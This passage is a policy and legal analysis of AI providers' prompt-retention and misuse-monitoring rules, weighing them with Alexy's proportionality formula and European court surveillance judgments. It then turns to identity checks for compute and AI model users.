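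### What remained by December

OpenAI had promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and refers to the white paper. Customers who want it must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

In the same documentation, OpenAI reserves two rights that customers could easily overlook. It may declare a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It then stores their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which no person reads unless the law requires it. Where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may also keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Both powers are more targeted than Anthropic's June rule, since OpenAI must select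 specific customers and notify them. But a customer who chose OpenAI because it "does not retain" prompts has a weaker promise than the phrase suggests. The exception for suspected child abuse images also remains.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a default minimum retention period of 30 days, and on November 9 the company added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to the models under the rule. Anthropic is releasing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to customers in phases. Customers must apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the form does not guarantee access.

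In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. A law firm that summarises its own files may qualify, but a start-up that sells a legal assistant to other firms would generally need separate terms for its customers.

### Whether the June rule was necessary

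The systems announced in August and September do not by themselves prove that the June rule was unnecessary, because an assessor should not fault a company for failing to use a system that did not yet exist. In June neither company had announced a system that could search for patterns across requests without holding the data itself. OpenAI was still testing its system in August, and Anthropic had not finished rolling out its own in November.

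But a company should also consider alternatives it could build. According to the roadmap, the March report's task was to identify how safeguards "could be improved by updating our data retention policies". That task takes retention as its starting point, whereas in a necessity review the company would start from the threat and consider what would meet it. The report may still have compared alternatives, but it is not public. Anthropic designed an alternative with over a hundred customers in the twelve weeks after the launch, or perhaps began earlier. It could have consulted the banks before the launch.

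The rule's breadth is harder to defend. In its mid-August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Less than three weeks later, it offered eligible customers the same model without retention, months before the replacement would be ready for everyone. Such an exemption needs no new technology, so on June 9 Anthropic could have exempted well-known organisations that use the model internally and kept the 30-day rule for everyone else.

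The exemption may not show that retention was useless, since Anthropic might have accepted a greater risk in September because it was losing customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that the *Wall Street Journal* read OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Anthropic had named competitors as a risk to its policy. But if Anthropic can accept the risk for commercial reasons, it cannot easily argue that the risk was too great to accept for the sake of privacy.

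Some retention may well have been necessary in June, but retention for every organisation probably was not. The case for the rule has since weakened. Once a customer can use a milder system that works about as well, the old rule is no longer necessary for that customer, even if it was justified at first. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly gives lawmakers room to make forecasts, but expects them to correct a law if the forecast behind it proves wrong. A retention rule should therefore include a date by which the company must look for alternatives again. Anthropic's rule had no such date, and customers looked for alternatives themselves.

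### Whether the alternatives detect as much

No public test compares the new systems with Anthropic's archive, and Anthropic has not published how many attacks it caught using the archive that real-time classifiers would have missed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The cases it describes involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which is under the 30-day rule, so the report offers no example of the rule at work. Attackers may have avoided the Mythos-class models because of their strict safeguards, or investigations may still have been under way.

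Even without figures, we can work out where each system should be weak. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer, which is sensible if someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an employee is misusing the system. But if the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker, so Anthropic has to rely on its checks on who may join and its real-time classifiers. OpenAI's system should handle this case better, because OpenAI receives at least the category and severity of the flag and can close the account.

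Attackers who spread their work over several organisations' accounts are a problem for both announced systems. A provider that holds all the logs can use software to compare them. If each customer holds its own logs, the software can still monitor activity within each customer, but neither announcement explains whether it can connect requests from different companies.

Investigations may also suffer. According to Gogia, Anthropic's June rule sought enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI's system leaves the case with the customer and the alert with the provider. A provider that sees only "cyber, severe" cannot study how the attack worked or give other customers a detailed warning. But the customer's own staff may know, for example, that the suspicious requests came from a security test they ordered.

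The archive is also limited because stored text helps only if software reads it, and companies do not necessarily read everything they keep. rud.is reports that the monitor examined 0.2% of one category of Anthropic's own internal traffic. That figure does not cover customers' traffic, so an assessor should ask for the equivalent for customers.

The two companies could settle much of this by having testers run the same simulated attacks against real-time classifiers alone, logs held by the customer, and an archive with human reviewers. Some attackers should pose as dishonest customers and others as thieves with stolen credentials, because how the systems compare probably depends most on that difference. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to think that the alternatives protect honest organisations about as well as the archive does, but not to assume that they work as well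 when the customer is dishonest.

### Why consumers get neither system

Both systems are for organisations. The companies already stored consumers' conversations and had never promised them zero retention, so nobody had to design a way to keep such a promise.

There are practical reasons too. A retired teacher has no cloud account to store logs in and no security team to receive alerts, so the alerts would go to her even if she were the one planning an attack. Many people also want to keep their old conversations. And a bank has lawyers and can threaten to take its business elsewhere, while she can only cancel a monthly subscription.

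These reasons explain why consumers cannot have the same system, but they do not show that the current one is necessary for consumers. OpenAI offers only some business customers a mode with encrypted logs and no routine human review, yet this mode does not require users to have their own storage or security team. A consumer version could encrypt conversations with a key stored on the user's phone and let software report only a category and a severity. Meta's private mode on WhatsApp already goes further, since Meta cannot read those conversations at all.

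The strongest objection is that the company knows little about most consumers. A business customer has passed some kind of approval and can check an alert against its own records, while a wrongly flagged consumer might need someone at the company to read the conversation and see that it was a short story. A user could choose to share the text for an appeal, as OpenAI's business customers can. But that would not help a user in danger who never appeals, and the company would have to act on a label alone. A company that relies on this objection still has to explain why it needs readable copies of conversations in which its software found nothing.

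## Weighing the gain against the intrusion, and adding safeguards

If a company shows that keeping everyone's prompts catches a few attacks that no milder measure would catch, the practice passes the necessity step. Someone still has to decide whether stopping those attacks is worth the intrusion on everyone else. Judges usually explain such decisions in prose, and readers often can't tell how the judges got from the facts to the result. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, wrote the reasoning as a formula to show that this kind of weighing can be rational.

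### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives each side three scores:

- *Intensity* is how badly the measure harms the right or, on the other side, how badly the competing interest would suffer without the measure. It scores 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious.
- *Abstract weight* is how much the right or interest matters in general, whatever the case, on the same scale. Many constitutional principles weigh the same, though Alexy ranks the right to life above general freedom of action.
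- *Reliability* is how certain the factual claims are. It scores 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

With *I*, *W* and *R* for the three scores, the formula is:

weight of the right = (*I* × *W* × *R* for the right) ÷ (*I* × *W* × *R* for the competing interest)

The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie that balancing cannot resolve, so the legislature may decide and the measure can stand.

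One of Alexy's examples concerns the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A Düsseldorf court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, and the case reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The judges there used only words, and Alexy added a numerical scale to show the structure of their reasoning. The court considered the award a serious interference with free expression (4). It thought the first phrase harmed the officer moderately at most (2), because the phrase belonged to a running joke in which the federal president appeared as a "born Citizen". The result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the magazine won on that point. The second phrase humiliated him, which the court considered serious (4), so the two sides were tied and the court let the damages for that phrase stand.

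### Scoring an archive and a milder system

In this example, privacy and security have equal abstract weight, so those weights cancel out. A company keeps every prompt for 30 days and lets its staff read them. The intrusion is serious (4) and certain to happen (1). Without the archive, some serious attacks might succeed (4), but the company can support this only with an argument that is not evidently false (1/4). Privacy scores 4 × 1 = 4 and security scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, so privacy prevails.

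If customers hold the logs and software sends the provider only an automated signal, the intrusion is light (1). With the same weak evidence, security and privacy tie at 1. If a test with planted attacks then makes the benefit plausible (1/2), security scores 2 to privacy's 1, and the measure prevails.

These scores are judgments, and a single changed judgment can reverse the result.

| Measure and assumptions | Privacy | Security | Result |
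|---|---|---|---|
| Archive that staff can read, weak evidence | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | Privacy prevails |
| The same archive, reliable evidence | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Tie |
| Customer-held logs, weak evidence | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | Tie |
| Customer-held logs, plausible evidence | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | Measure prevails |
| Customer-held logs, weak evidence, but a moderate intrusion because employers can read them | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | Privacy prevails |
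| Customer-held logs, weak evidence, and only moderate harm without them | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | Privacy prevails |

A safety team might object to giving life and privacy equal abstract weights, since the attacks could kill people. If protecting life has an abstract weight of 4 and privacy 2, the archive supported by weak evidence still loses, by 8 to 4. It ties only if privacy has the lowest abstract weight.

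An assessor also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If nobody knows whether the archive would stop an attack, that uncertainty lowers the reliability score, so the assessor should score intensity as if the company's claim were true.

Alexy also uses the formula to work out how serious an interference can be justified. When the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the German ban on cannabis, it accepted that the lawmakers' factual assumptions were uncertain but "maintainable", which he scores as 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), the case for the ban came to 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the ban could stand only if it interfered with liberty no more than moderately.

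A regulator can use the same calculation to set limits before considering a particular product. With equal abstract weights, weak evidence justifies at most a light intrusion, and plausible evidence at most a moderate one. A serious intrusion needs reliable evidence, and even then the gain only equals the intrusion. Such a tie is enough for a parliament, because voters chose it to settle these questions. A company's safety team is unelected, so a regulator could reasonably expect more from it. However, the GDPR seems to accept a tie from a company, since it requires only that users' interests not take precedence.

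### Whether anyone can compare privacy with security

The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. Several legal scholars have developed this objection. Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that the appearance of measurement hides the moral reasoning that cases about rights require. Grégoire Webber adds that it makes political choices look technical. Francisco Urbina argues that such different values have no common measure, so telling a judge to find the greater one gives no guidance.

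Alexy replies that judges compare how much a fine and an insult each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. The constitution gives them a shared point of view, and a rough scale is then enough to make the comparison. This works better in a court than in a company, where a safety engineer and a privacy lawyer may share no such point of view. They could adopt the point of view of the law that applies to them, but they would first have to agree to it.

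The objection also varies in strength. *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* lists sceptics who consider conflicting principles noncomparable, incommensurable, incomparable or vague. If privacy and security merely lack a common unit, people can still judge extreme cases, such as whether a company should read a million people's conversations to catch one shoplifter. If the two were truly incomparable, there would be no basis for saying even that this is wrong, and hardly anyone believes that. The objection is therefore convincing mainly for cases in the middle, where Alexy's scale often gives a tie anyway.

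*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* points out that critics of balancing also need an alternative, and examines several. Courts could stop before the balancing step, but then, as Rupprecht Krauss objected in 1953, a negligible gain could justify a severe intrusion. They could return to the *Wednesbury* standard, but almost any archive would pass. Or they could use fixed rules, such as a ban on reading conversations between lawyers and clients. These are easy to apply, but whoever writes them has to weigh the same values beforehand.

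Matthias Klatt, a legal philosopher quoted in the University of Graz's *What is proportional*, says that the EU's Court of Justice often leaves out the last step of its proportionality test, weighing the gain against the intrusion, and that this makes the test incomplete.

### What the choice of scale does to the result

Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees worried that scores would create false confidence. The weight formula gives that worry some support, because the tie in the table depends partly on the numbers Alexy chose for intensity. Alexy could have used 1, 2 and 3 instead. The archive with weak evidence would still lose, with privacy scoring 3 and security 3/4. But customer-held logs with weak evidence would no longer tie, because privacy would score 1 and security only 3/4.

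Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine steps, on which each score is double the one before. On that scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street gives a result of 256. If the scores rose evenly from 1 to 9 and judges subtracted one side from the other, the result would be only 8. Alexy chose his numbers because he thinks the larger result better reflects how quickly a right gains force as the interference becomes more severe. That is sensible, but it is another judgment.

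Alexy rejects still finer scales because nobody could justify a score like "seriously slightly moderate". He also accepts that judges can sometimes barely tell light from serious. An assessor should therefore write down the reasons for each score before doing any arithmetic, then check whether the result survives a different scale. If it doesn't, the case is too close for the formula to decide, but the scores still show where two people disagree. They may disagree about how serious the intrusion is or about how good the evidence is, and a better test will settle only the disagreement about the evidence.

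### A catastrophe large enough to justify anything

An engineered virus could kill a hundred million people. If storing everyone's prompts lowered the chance of that by one in a million each year, it would save a hundred lives a year on average. That seems to justify a large loss of privacy, and assuming a deadlier virus would seem to justify an even larger one. This supports an older complaint, summarised in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, that balancing deprives rights of the force they should have.

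Alexy's three-step scale blocks this argument only because it caps harm scores at 4. A critic can fairly call that cap arbitrary, since it gives a virus and a break-in at one hospital the same score. If the virus scored 64, the security side would still score 16 with the weakest evidence, which would easily justify the archive.

One reply is to count as gain only what the measure itself contributes. Alexy's formula already does this, since it defines the importance of security as what security would lose if the company did *not* keep the prompts. The archive's gain is therefore only the deaths it would prevent, which a company can estimate with the marginal-benefit formula. This answers the common claim that a measure justifies any intrusion because it "prevents a pandemic", but not the more careful version, which already counts only one chance in a million. The true effect could also be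 zero, if a skilled attacker would use an open-weight model instead. It could even be negative, because the archive would hold the questions of many virologists in one place, and a thief who stole them might learn something useful.

Weak evidence also lowers the weight of the claim. Nobody can tell a reduction of one in a million from one in a billion, which would save one life every ten years. Alexy's scale doesn't discount such guesses enough, because even a claim that is "not evidently false" keeps a quarter of its weight, while the imagined harm can grow without limit. For this reply to work, the discount has to keep growing as the claim becomes more speculative, and a made-up number should get no weight.

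A made-up number would also justify far too much, such as searching every biology student's home. If a company really believed the number, it could protect the public without storing anyone's conversations, by blocking almost all biology questions or withdrawing the model.

A third reply is that nobody may trade away the core of a right, which the EU Charter calls its "essence". In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law impaired the "very essence" of the right to private life by giving the authorities general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards. Alexy arrives at a similar limit by balancing. He thinks stronger reasons can hardly ever justify an extraordinarily serious interference, because each further reason adds less.

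An absolute limit stops the catastrophe argument completely, but it is hard to say what belongs to the core. The judges in *Podchasov* referred to access without sufficient safeguards, so a well-guarded archive might fall outside the core. An absolute limit would also apply if the authorities knew that someone planned to release a virus next week and had described the plan to a chatbot. Few people would want them to leave those conversations unread. Ordinary balancing could permit a search in that case, because the threat is concrete and the search could be brief and limited to one plan.

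The catastrophe argument can therefore justify a temporary search when there is good evidence that the danger is real and that the search would help. It does not yet justify permanently archiving everyone's conversations, because nobody has shown how much that would reduce the danger.

### Why courts look at safeguards instead

Critics of balancing also argue that judges rarely weigh security measures strictly, and the record partly supports them. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) considered Britain's mass interception of international communications, which Edward Snowden had disclosed. British agencies chose internet cables and copied everything that passed through them. Software searched the copies for terms called selectors, such as a suspect's email address, and analysts read some of the results.

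The judges gave states wide discretion over whether to operate such a system, but much less over how to run it. Panopticon's *The Grand Chamber, Bulk Interception and a Curate’s Egg* explains that they described four stages: collecting the communications, searching them, having analysts examine them, and keeping and using the results. The intrusion is fairly light at first and grows at each stage, so the need for safeguards grows too.

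The court found Britain's safeguards inadequate. A government minister approved the warrants, although the court requires approval by a body independent of the government. Warrant applications did not have to state which categories of selectors the agencies would use. Nobody had to approve a selector in advance, even if it was linked to a particular person.

In a separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, one judge objected that the court had conceded too much by letting states intercept communications without suspicion, even to investigate a particular person for a particular crime. The criticism is fair, because the court never seriously asked whether the interception caught enough to justify the intrusion, and good procedures can't show that it did. A regulator assessing an AI company should ask that question, and has less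 reason to defer to the company than the court had to defer to the state. The company has no comparable intelligence secrets, and it benefits commercially if its product is judged safe enough to sell.

Three years later the court was stricter in *Podchasov*, which is closer to prompt retention because it concerned stored content. A Russian law required messaging services to keep the content of all communications for six months and the data about them for a year, and to give the security agencies whatever they needed to decrypt messages. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, had no evidence that anyone had read his messages, but the court held that the law's existence alone interfered with his privacy. The judges were "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention", which covered everyone, whether or not they were suspected of anything.

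The court also held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. The Russian security service had asked Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six suspects, and Telegram answered that it could comply only by weakening encryption for everyone. The Russian government did not refute this. A law that forced AI companies to open private modes like Meta's would probably meet the same objection if the companies could not open one user's conversations without exposing other users' conversations.

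### How safeguards change the weighing

Some safeguards make the intrusion less severe. If a company deletes prompts on schedule, bans other uses and lets staff open a conversation only after it is flagged and a colleague approves, storing the prompts might count as a moderate intrusion (2) instead of a serious one (4). A serious benefit supported by plausible evidence scores 2, so it would then equal the intrusion instead of being outweighed 4 to 2. Other safeguards, such as published error rates and regular reviews, improve the evidence. They are also worth having because they may reveal that the measure doesn't work.

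The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly when it accepted that a state may authorise interception on fairly wide grounds if the system as a whole contains enough safeguards to compensate. But safeguards cannot justify a measure that has no benefit, so an archive that never helps catch anyone is unjustified even if it intrudes only slightly.

The court examines eight points in national law: the grounds for interception, whose communications the agencies may intercept, how they obtain approval, how they select and use material, how they share it, how long they keep it, who supervises them, and who reviews their compliance afterwards. These criteria bind states, including any state that orders AI companies to monitor their users. A company that monitors users on its own initiative can adopt them as a standard.

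| Safeguard | What the court required or noted in the British rules | What an AI provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Only vetted, trained analysts could read material, and they had to record why they needed it | Make reviewers give a reason before a conversation opens, and show them only the relevant part |
| Limits on reuse | Agencies could share only what a recipient needed to know for an authorised purpose | List the permitted uses, and bind every recipient to secure storage and no further sharing |
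| Independent approval | A body independent of the government must know the purpose and the cables | Have an outside body approve the purpose, the products and the kinds of signal the software looks for |
| Notice | States need not notify people if anyone who suspects interception can complain | Tell affected users, after a delay if an early notice would warn an attacker |
| Appeal | Without notice, an independent body must give reasoned, binding decisions | Let someone outside the safety team reopen accounts and order deletion |
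| Deletion | Agencies had to set maximum periods and automate deletion where possible | Delete automatically, and publish the period the company really uses |
| Error rates | Agencies must keep detailed records at each stage, and the court considers how a system works in practice | Publish how often each tool and each stage of review is wrong |
| Expiry date | Warrants lapsed after three or six months unless the minister renewed them | End the measure automatically unless the outside body renews it |
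| Review | An independent commissioner inspected the agencies and published reports | Let an outside inspector choose the cases and interview staff |

The requirement to publish error rates goes further than the court did, but without those rates nobody outside the company can judge how a classifier works in practice.

Independent approval will probably be the hardest safeguard for a company to accept. In Britain, several officials examined each application before it reached the minister. The court called this scrutiny valuable but held that the system lacked a fundamental safeguard. A chief executive who approves a plan from the company's own safety team is in much the same position as the minister. The approver must be able to refuse, though it need not be a judge.

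Companies often say that they can't disclose what their software looks for. Britain made a similar argument about selectors, and the court accepted that a warrant could not list them all but required it to list their categories. An AI company could likewise keep its exact signals secret but tell the approving body which categories they cover, such as malware and stolen passwords. The court also wanted stricter rules for selectors that identify a person. The company should therefore require a written justification and a second person's approval before an employee searches the archive for everything a particular user wrote, even if it doesn't require them for a general malware search.

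Notifying users that a reviewer has read their conversations is difficult because an attacker could use the notices to learn what wording triggers a flag. But a nurse whose conversation a reviewer found harmless has a good claim to know. The company could tell her some weeks later that someone had read one of her conversations, without naming the signal that flagged it. The court's alternative is useful for anyone who never gets a notice. A user who merely suspects that staff have read her conversations should be able to ask an independent person to check, and to have the material deleted if staff had no good reason to read it.

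Rules on sharing should cover what a company receives as well as what it gives away. In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted Britain's rules for obtaining intercepted material from foreign agencies. Four judges, including Lemmens and Vehabović, dissented on that point but otherwise agreed with the judgment. AI companies that warn each other about banned users raise a similar problem. A company that is not allowed to keep a user's conversations should not be able to get them from a competitor.

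An expiry date does little good if renewal is a formality. A British application to renew an interception warrant had to repeat all the information in the original, assess what the interception had achieved so far and explain why it was still necessary. A company that wants to keep storing prompts could similarly report how many attacks it detected only because it had stored them. If it detected none in six months, it needs a stronger reason to continue than its original one.

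These safeguards cost money, and a start-up with ten employees cannot run its own complaints body. It could share one with other firms, or choose a measure that stores nothing and so needs far fewer safeguards.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Russian law required a court to authorise access to stored messages, and the Russian government relied on this in *Podchasov*. But officials did not have to show the authorisation to the messaging service. The service had to install equipment that gave the security agencies direct remote access, so they could read messages without court authorisation. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a system "particularly prone to abuse".

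The clearest sign that a safeguard exists only on paper is that people can do what it forbids. An inspector can test for this by asking an engineer to try to open a conversation without an approved reason. If it opens, the rule depends on the honesty of everyone with a password. The same test applies to police access. A company has a real safeguard if it checks each warrant before sending anything, but not if officers can fetch conversations themselves through an online portal.

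Wording can also be too general to restrict anyone. The certificates that limited what British analysts could read used descriptions such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", and the court found that they imposed no meaningful restriction. "Conversations relevant to user safety" would restrict access just as little. Stated reasons can be too general as well. British analysts who added a selector chose a phrase from a drop-down menu, then had to explain in their own words why they needed it, and the commissioner who read these explanations was impressed. If a company's form has only the menu, its log will contain thousands of identical reasons, and an inspector will learn nothing from them.

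A lack of complaints is weak evidence of success. In Russia, the authorities never told people they had been under surveillance, so few could have known to complain. A company that reports no appeals should show that the people it flagged knew they could appeal. The reviewer's powers also matter. The European Court of Human Rights requires the reviewer's decisions to be binding where people are not notified, and a reviewer who can only make recommendations depends on the team under review to accept them.

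Some safeguards are followed in practice but not guaranteed by published rules. British agencies told the court that they normally deleted selected communications within a few months, while the public rules allowed up to two years in most cases. The judges would have preferred the rules to include the shorter periods, because an agency can abandon an unpublished practice without telling anyone. Similarly, a company that says its staff never read conversations can start reading them without telling users if its terms already permit it.

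The quickest way to test safeguards is to ask when each one last stopped something. The company should be able to name a request that the approving body refused or narrowed, an employee who lost access for opening a conversation without good reason, and a proposed use of the data that it rejected. British inspectors could check such answers. In 2016 they examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of that year. They chose the cases themselves and questioned the staff involved. After each inspection, the inspected agency had two months to report what it had done about the recommendations. A comparable inspection of an AI company would have to let the inspector choose which cases to examine.

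## Applying the test to identity checks for models and computing power

Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to return under another name, and to keep the most dangerous tools away from people the provider hasn't identified. Safeguards on an archive don't stop banned users from returning, because they control what staff do with conversations.

A name and a date of birth reveal much less than a month of conversations. But an identity check can exclude people entirely, and it ends anonymous use for everyone it covers. In 2026, checks range from those covering a few large data-centre customers to those covering anyone whose age a program can't estimate.

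### Who has to show what

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks for customers who rent computing power. Training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that most developers rent them. The provider already counts chip-hours for billing and can convert them into a total number of calculations. Only customers whose total exceeds a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, would have to identify themselves. The provider would record the company's registration, its directors and its *beneficial owners*, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the computing is for and report customers who match a government list of warning signs. It would not look at customers' code or data.

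The US Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a much broader rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreign resellers to do the same. The proposal rested partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the proposal as unfinished in March 2025.

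A rule that did take effect, on November 19, 2026, works through export licences. US controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion that export controls do not cover computing power provided over a network. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule regulates chips, but a data centre can hardly comply without finding out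 who owns its customers. A bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

AI companies also run their own checks. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that want certain models through its API. A representative shows a government photo ID, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. For models with strong cyber abilities, companies select the users. Anthropic approves each partner that uses Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives verified security professionals more help than other users get.

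Consumers may face identity checks or age checks. Anthropic asks some Claude users for identity documents, under a privacy policy in force since July 8, 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT's consumer users from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. If the estimate indicates that a user may be under 18, or is inconclusive, ChatGPT switches to a restricted version. Adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age with a selfie or an ID.

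| Check | Who is asked | What is collected | Who stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers who rent enough computing to train a leading model | Company records, owners' details, purpose, amount of use | The computing provider |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | All foreign customers of US cloud providers | Identity and contact details | The cloud provider or reseller |
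| US export rule of November 2026 | In practice, data centre customers who may have an owner in an embargoed country | Location of headquarters and ultimate parent | The data centre and its suppliers |
| OpenAI's organisation check | Organisations that want certain models | A representative's photo ID | An outside verification company |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that apply | Identity, employer or purpose | The AI company and its verification partner |
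| Anthropic's consumer check | Some users | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie and a template of the face | Persona, an outside company |
| OpenAI's age prediction | Everyone on consumer plans; documents only from adults who object | Account and usage signals; a selfie or ID | OpenAI; Persona for selfies and IDs |

### Four judgments on having to identify oneself

In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), two users of prepaid mobile phones challenged a law that made telephone companies record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a SIM card. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law by six votes to one. The judges considered the intrusion "of a rather limited nature" because the record did not show whom people called or where they were. The applicants objected that criminals could use false names or foreign cards and that nobody had shown a fall in crime. The judges replied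 that a rule can be useful even if some people get round it. They also gave weight to the safeguards, which required an authority to have its own legal basis for requesting the data and independent data protection authorities to supervise the requests.

Judge Ranzoni dissented because the record, though it contains little itself, links a person to every call made from a number. Vermeulen (2020) thought the majority used EU case law selectively but did not reach the wrong result. The court declined to decide whether people have a right to communicate anonymously. In his statement *No right to anonymous communications*, Patrick Breyer, one of the applicants, objects that whistleblowers and people in need of advice often fall silent without anonymity.

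In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before they could post. Its Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023) gives the reasons in English. The judges accepted the aim of curbing insults, defamation and illegal content, and agreed that the rule was a suitable means. But they found it unnecessary because the police could usually trace offenders through IP addresses, websites could take posts down, and victims could sue. Websites also had to keep the identity data until six months after a post was removed, so they had to keep it indefinitely if the post stayed up.

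The judges considered evidence of the rule's results only at the balancing step. The regulator defending the rule submitted research that did not show a significant fall in abusive posts. Users had moved to foreign websites. In 2009 YouTube had switched off uploads under its Korean setting instead of checking users' identities, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not post at all. A decade later the court upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, but only by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

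In 2018, India's Supreme Court voted four to one to let the government require Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a resident's fingerprints and iris scans, for welfare payments and tax returns. But it struck down a 2017 rule that would have blocked any bank account whose owner failed to link it to Aadhaar. The government had not explained how linking every account would stop money laundering, and banks already verified customers with other documents. The majority also objected that the rule treated every resident as a suspect. The court struck down compulsory linking of mobile numbers as well, because the requirement rested only on a government circular and because the misuse of SIM cards by a few people did not justify intruding on the whole population.

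In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law forbids websites to keep the identifying data. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so Texas did not have to show that filters on children's devices would work less well. Justice Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny, partly because adults have to identify themselves to view something they may prefer to keep private.

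*Breyer* and the Aadhaar judgment reached opposite results on the registration of ordinary phone users. Part of the difference is that Germany required a name, while India required a number tied to people's fingerprints. The Strasbourg court also gave states discretion because they disagreed about SIM registration, while the Indian judges asked their government for an explanation and did not get one.

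### Checks on large computing customers

Compute checks have a good chance of passing the test if their aim is stated narrowly. A computing threshold suits the aim of finding out who is training the most capable models, but it is poorly suited to preventing biological weapons because, as Egan and Heim themselves note, some specialised models that raise such concerns needed little computing. Training thresholds are also becoming a worse fit. Goemans and colleagues describe how a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger ones such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used more computing to answer each question. A customer can therefore stay below a training threshold and still obtain a capable system.

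The American rule instead aims to enforce export controls. BIS (2026) wants to keep companies from getting round limits on chip sales by renting the chips. It did not estimate how much they rent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100 chips by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, there is a real loophole, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it the rule will close.

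The main doubt at the suitability step is whether developers could evade the checks. Bank customers who wanted to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000 broke their payments into smaller ones, and a developer could similarly divide a project among several providers or shell companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, although American competition law may restrict them. Splitting a training run should be harder than splitting a payment, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between data centres waste much of the chips' capacity. Bank checks have recovered little money, but they have to find a few criminals among millions of customers, whereas almost every computing customer above the threshold is of interest.

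At the necessity step, the obvious alternatives to identity checks, such as banning foreign access or refusing to export chips at all, are worse for customers. A provider that knows its customer can cut off one project without affecting the rest, whereas a seller can't recall a chip after selling it. The 2024 proposal would have been much harder to defend than Egan and Heim's because it covered a Danish student renting one server for a website as well as a company training a leading model.

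Balancing is fairly easy because companies have already given most of this information to their banks, and the provider learns only a short statement of what the customer's model is for. It is harder for directors and owners, whose home addresses are personal data whatever the size of the company. A provider could verify these addresses and then delete them.

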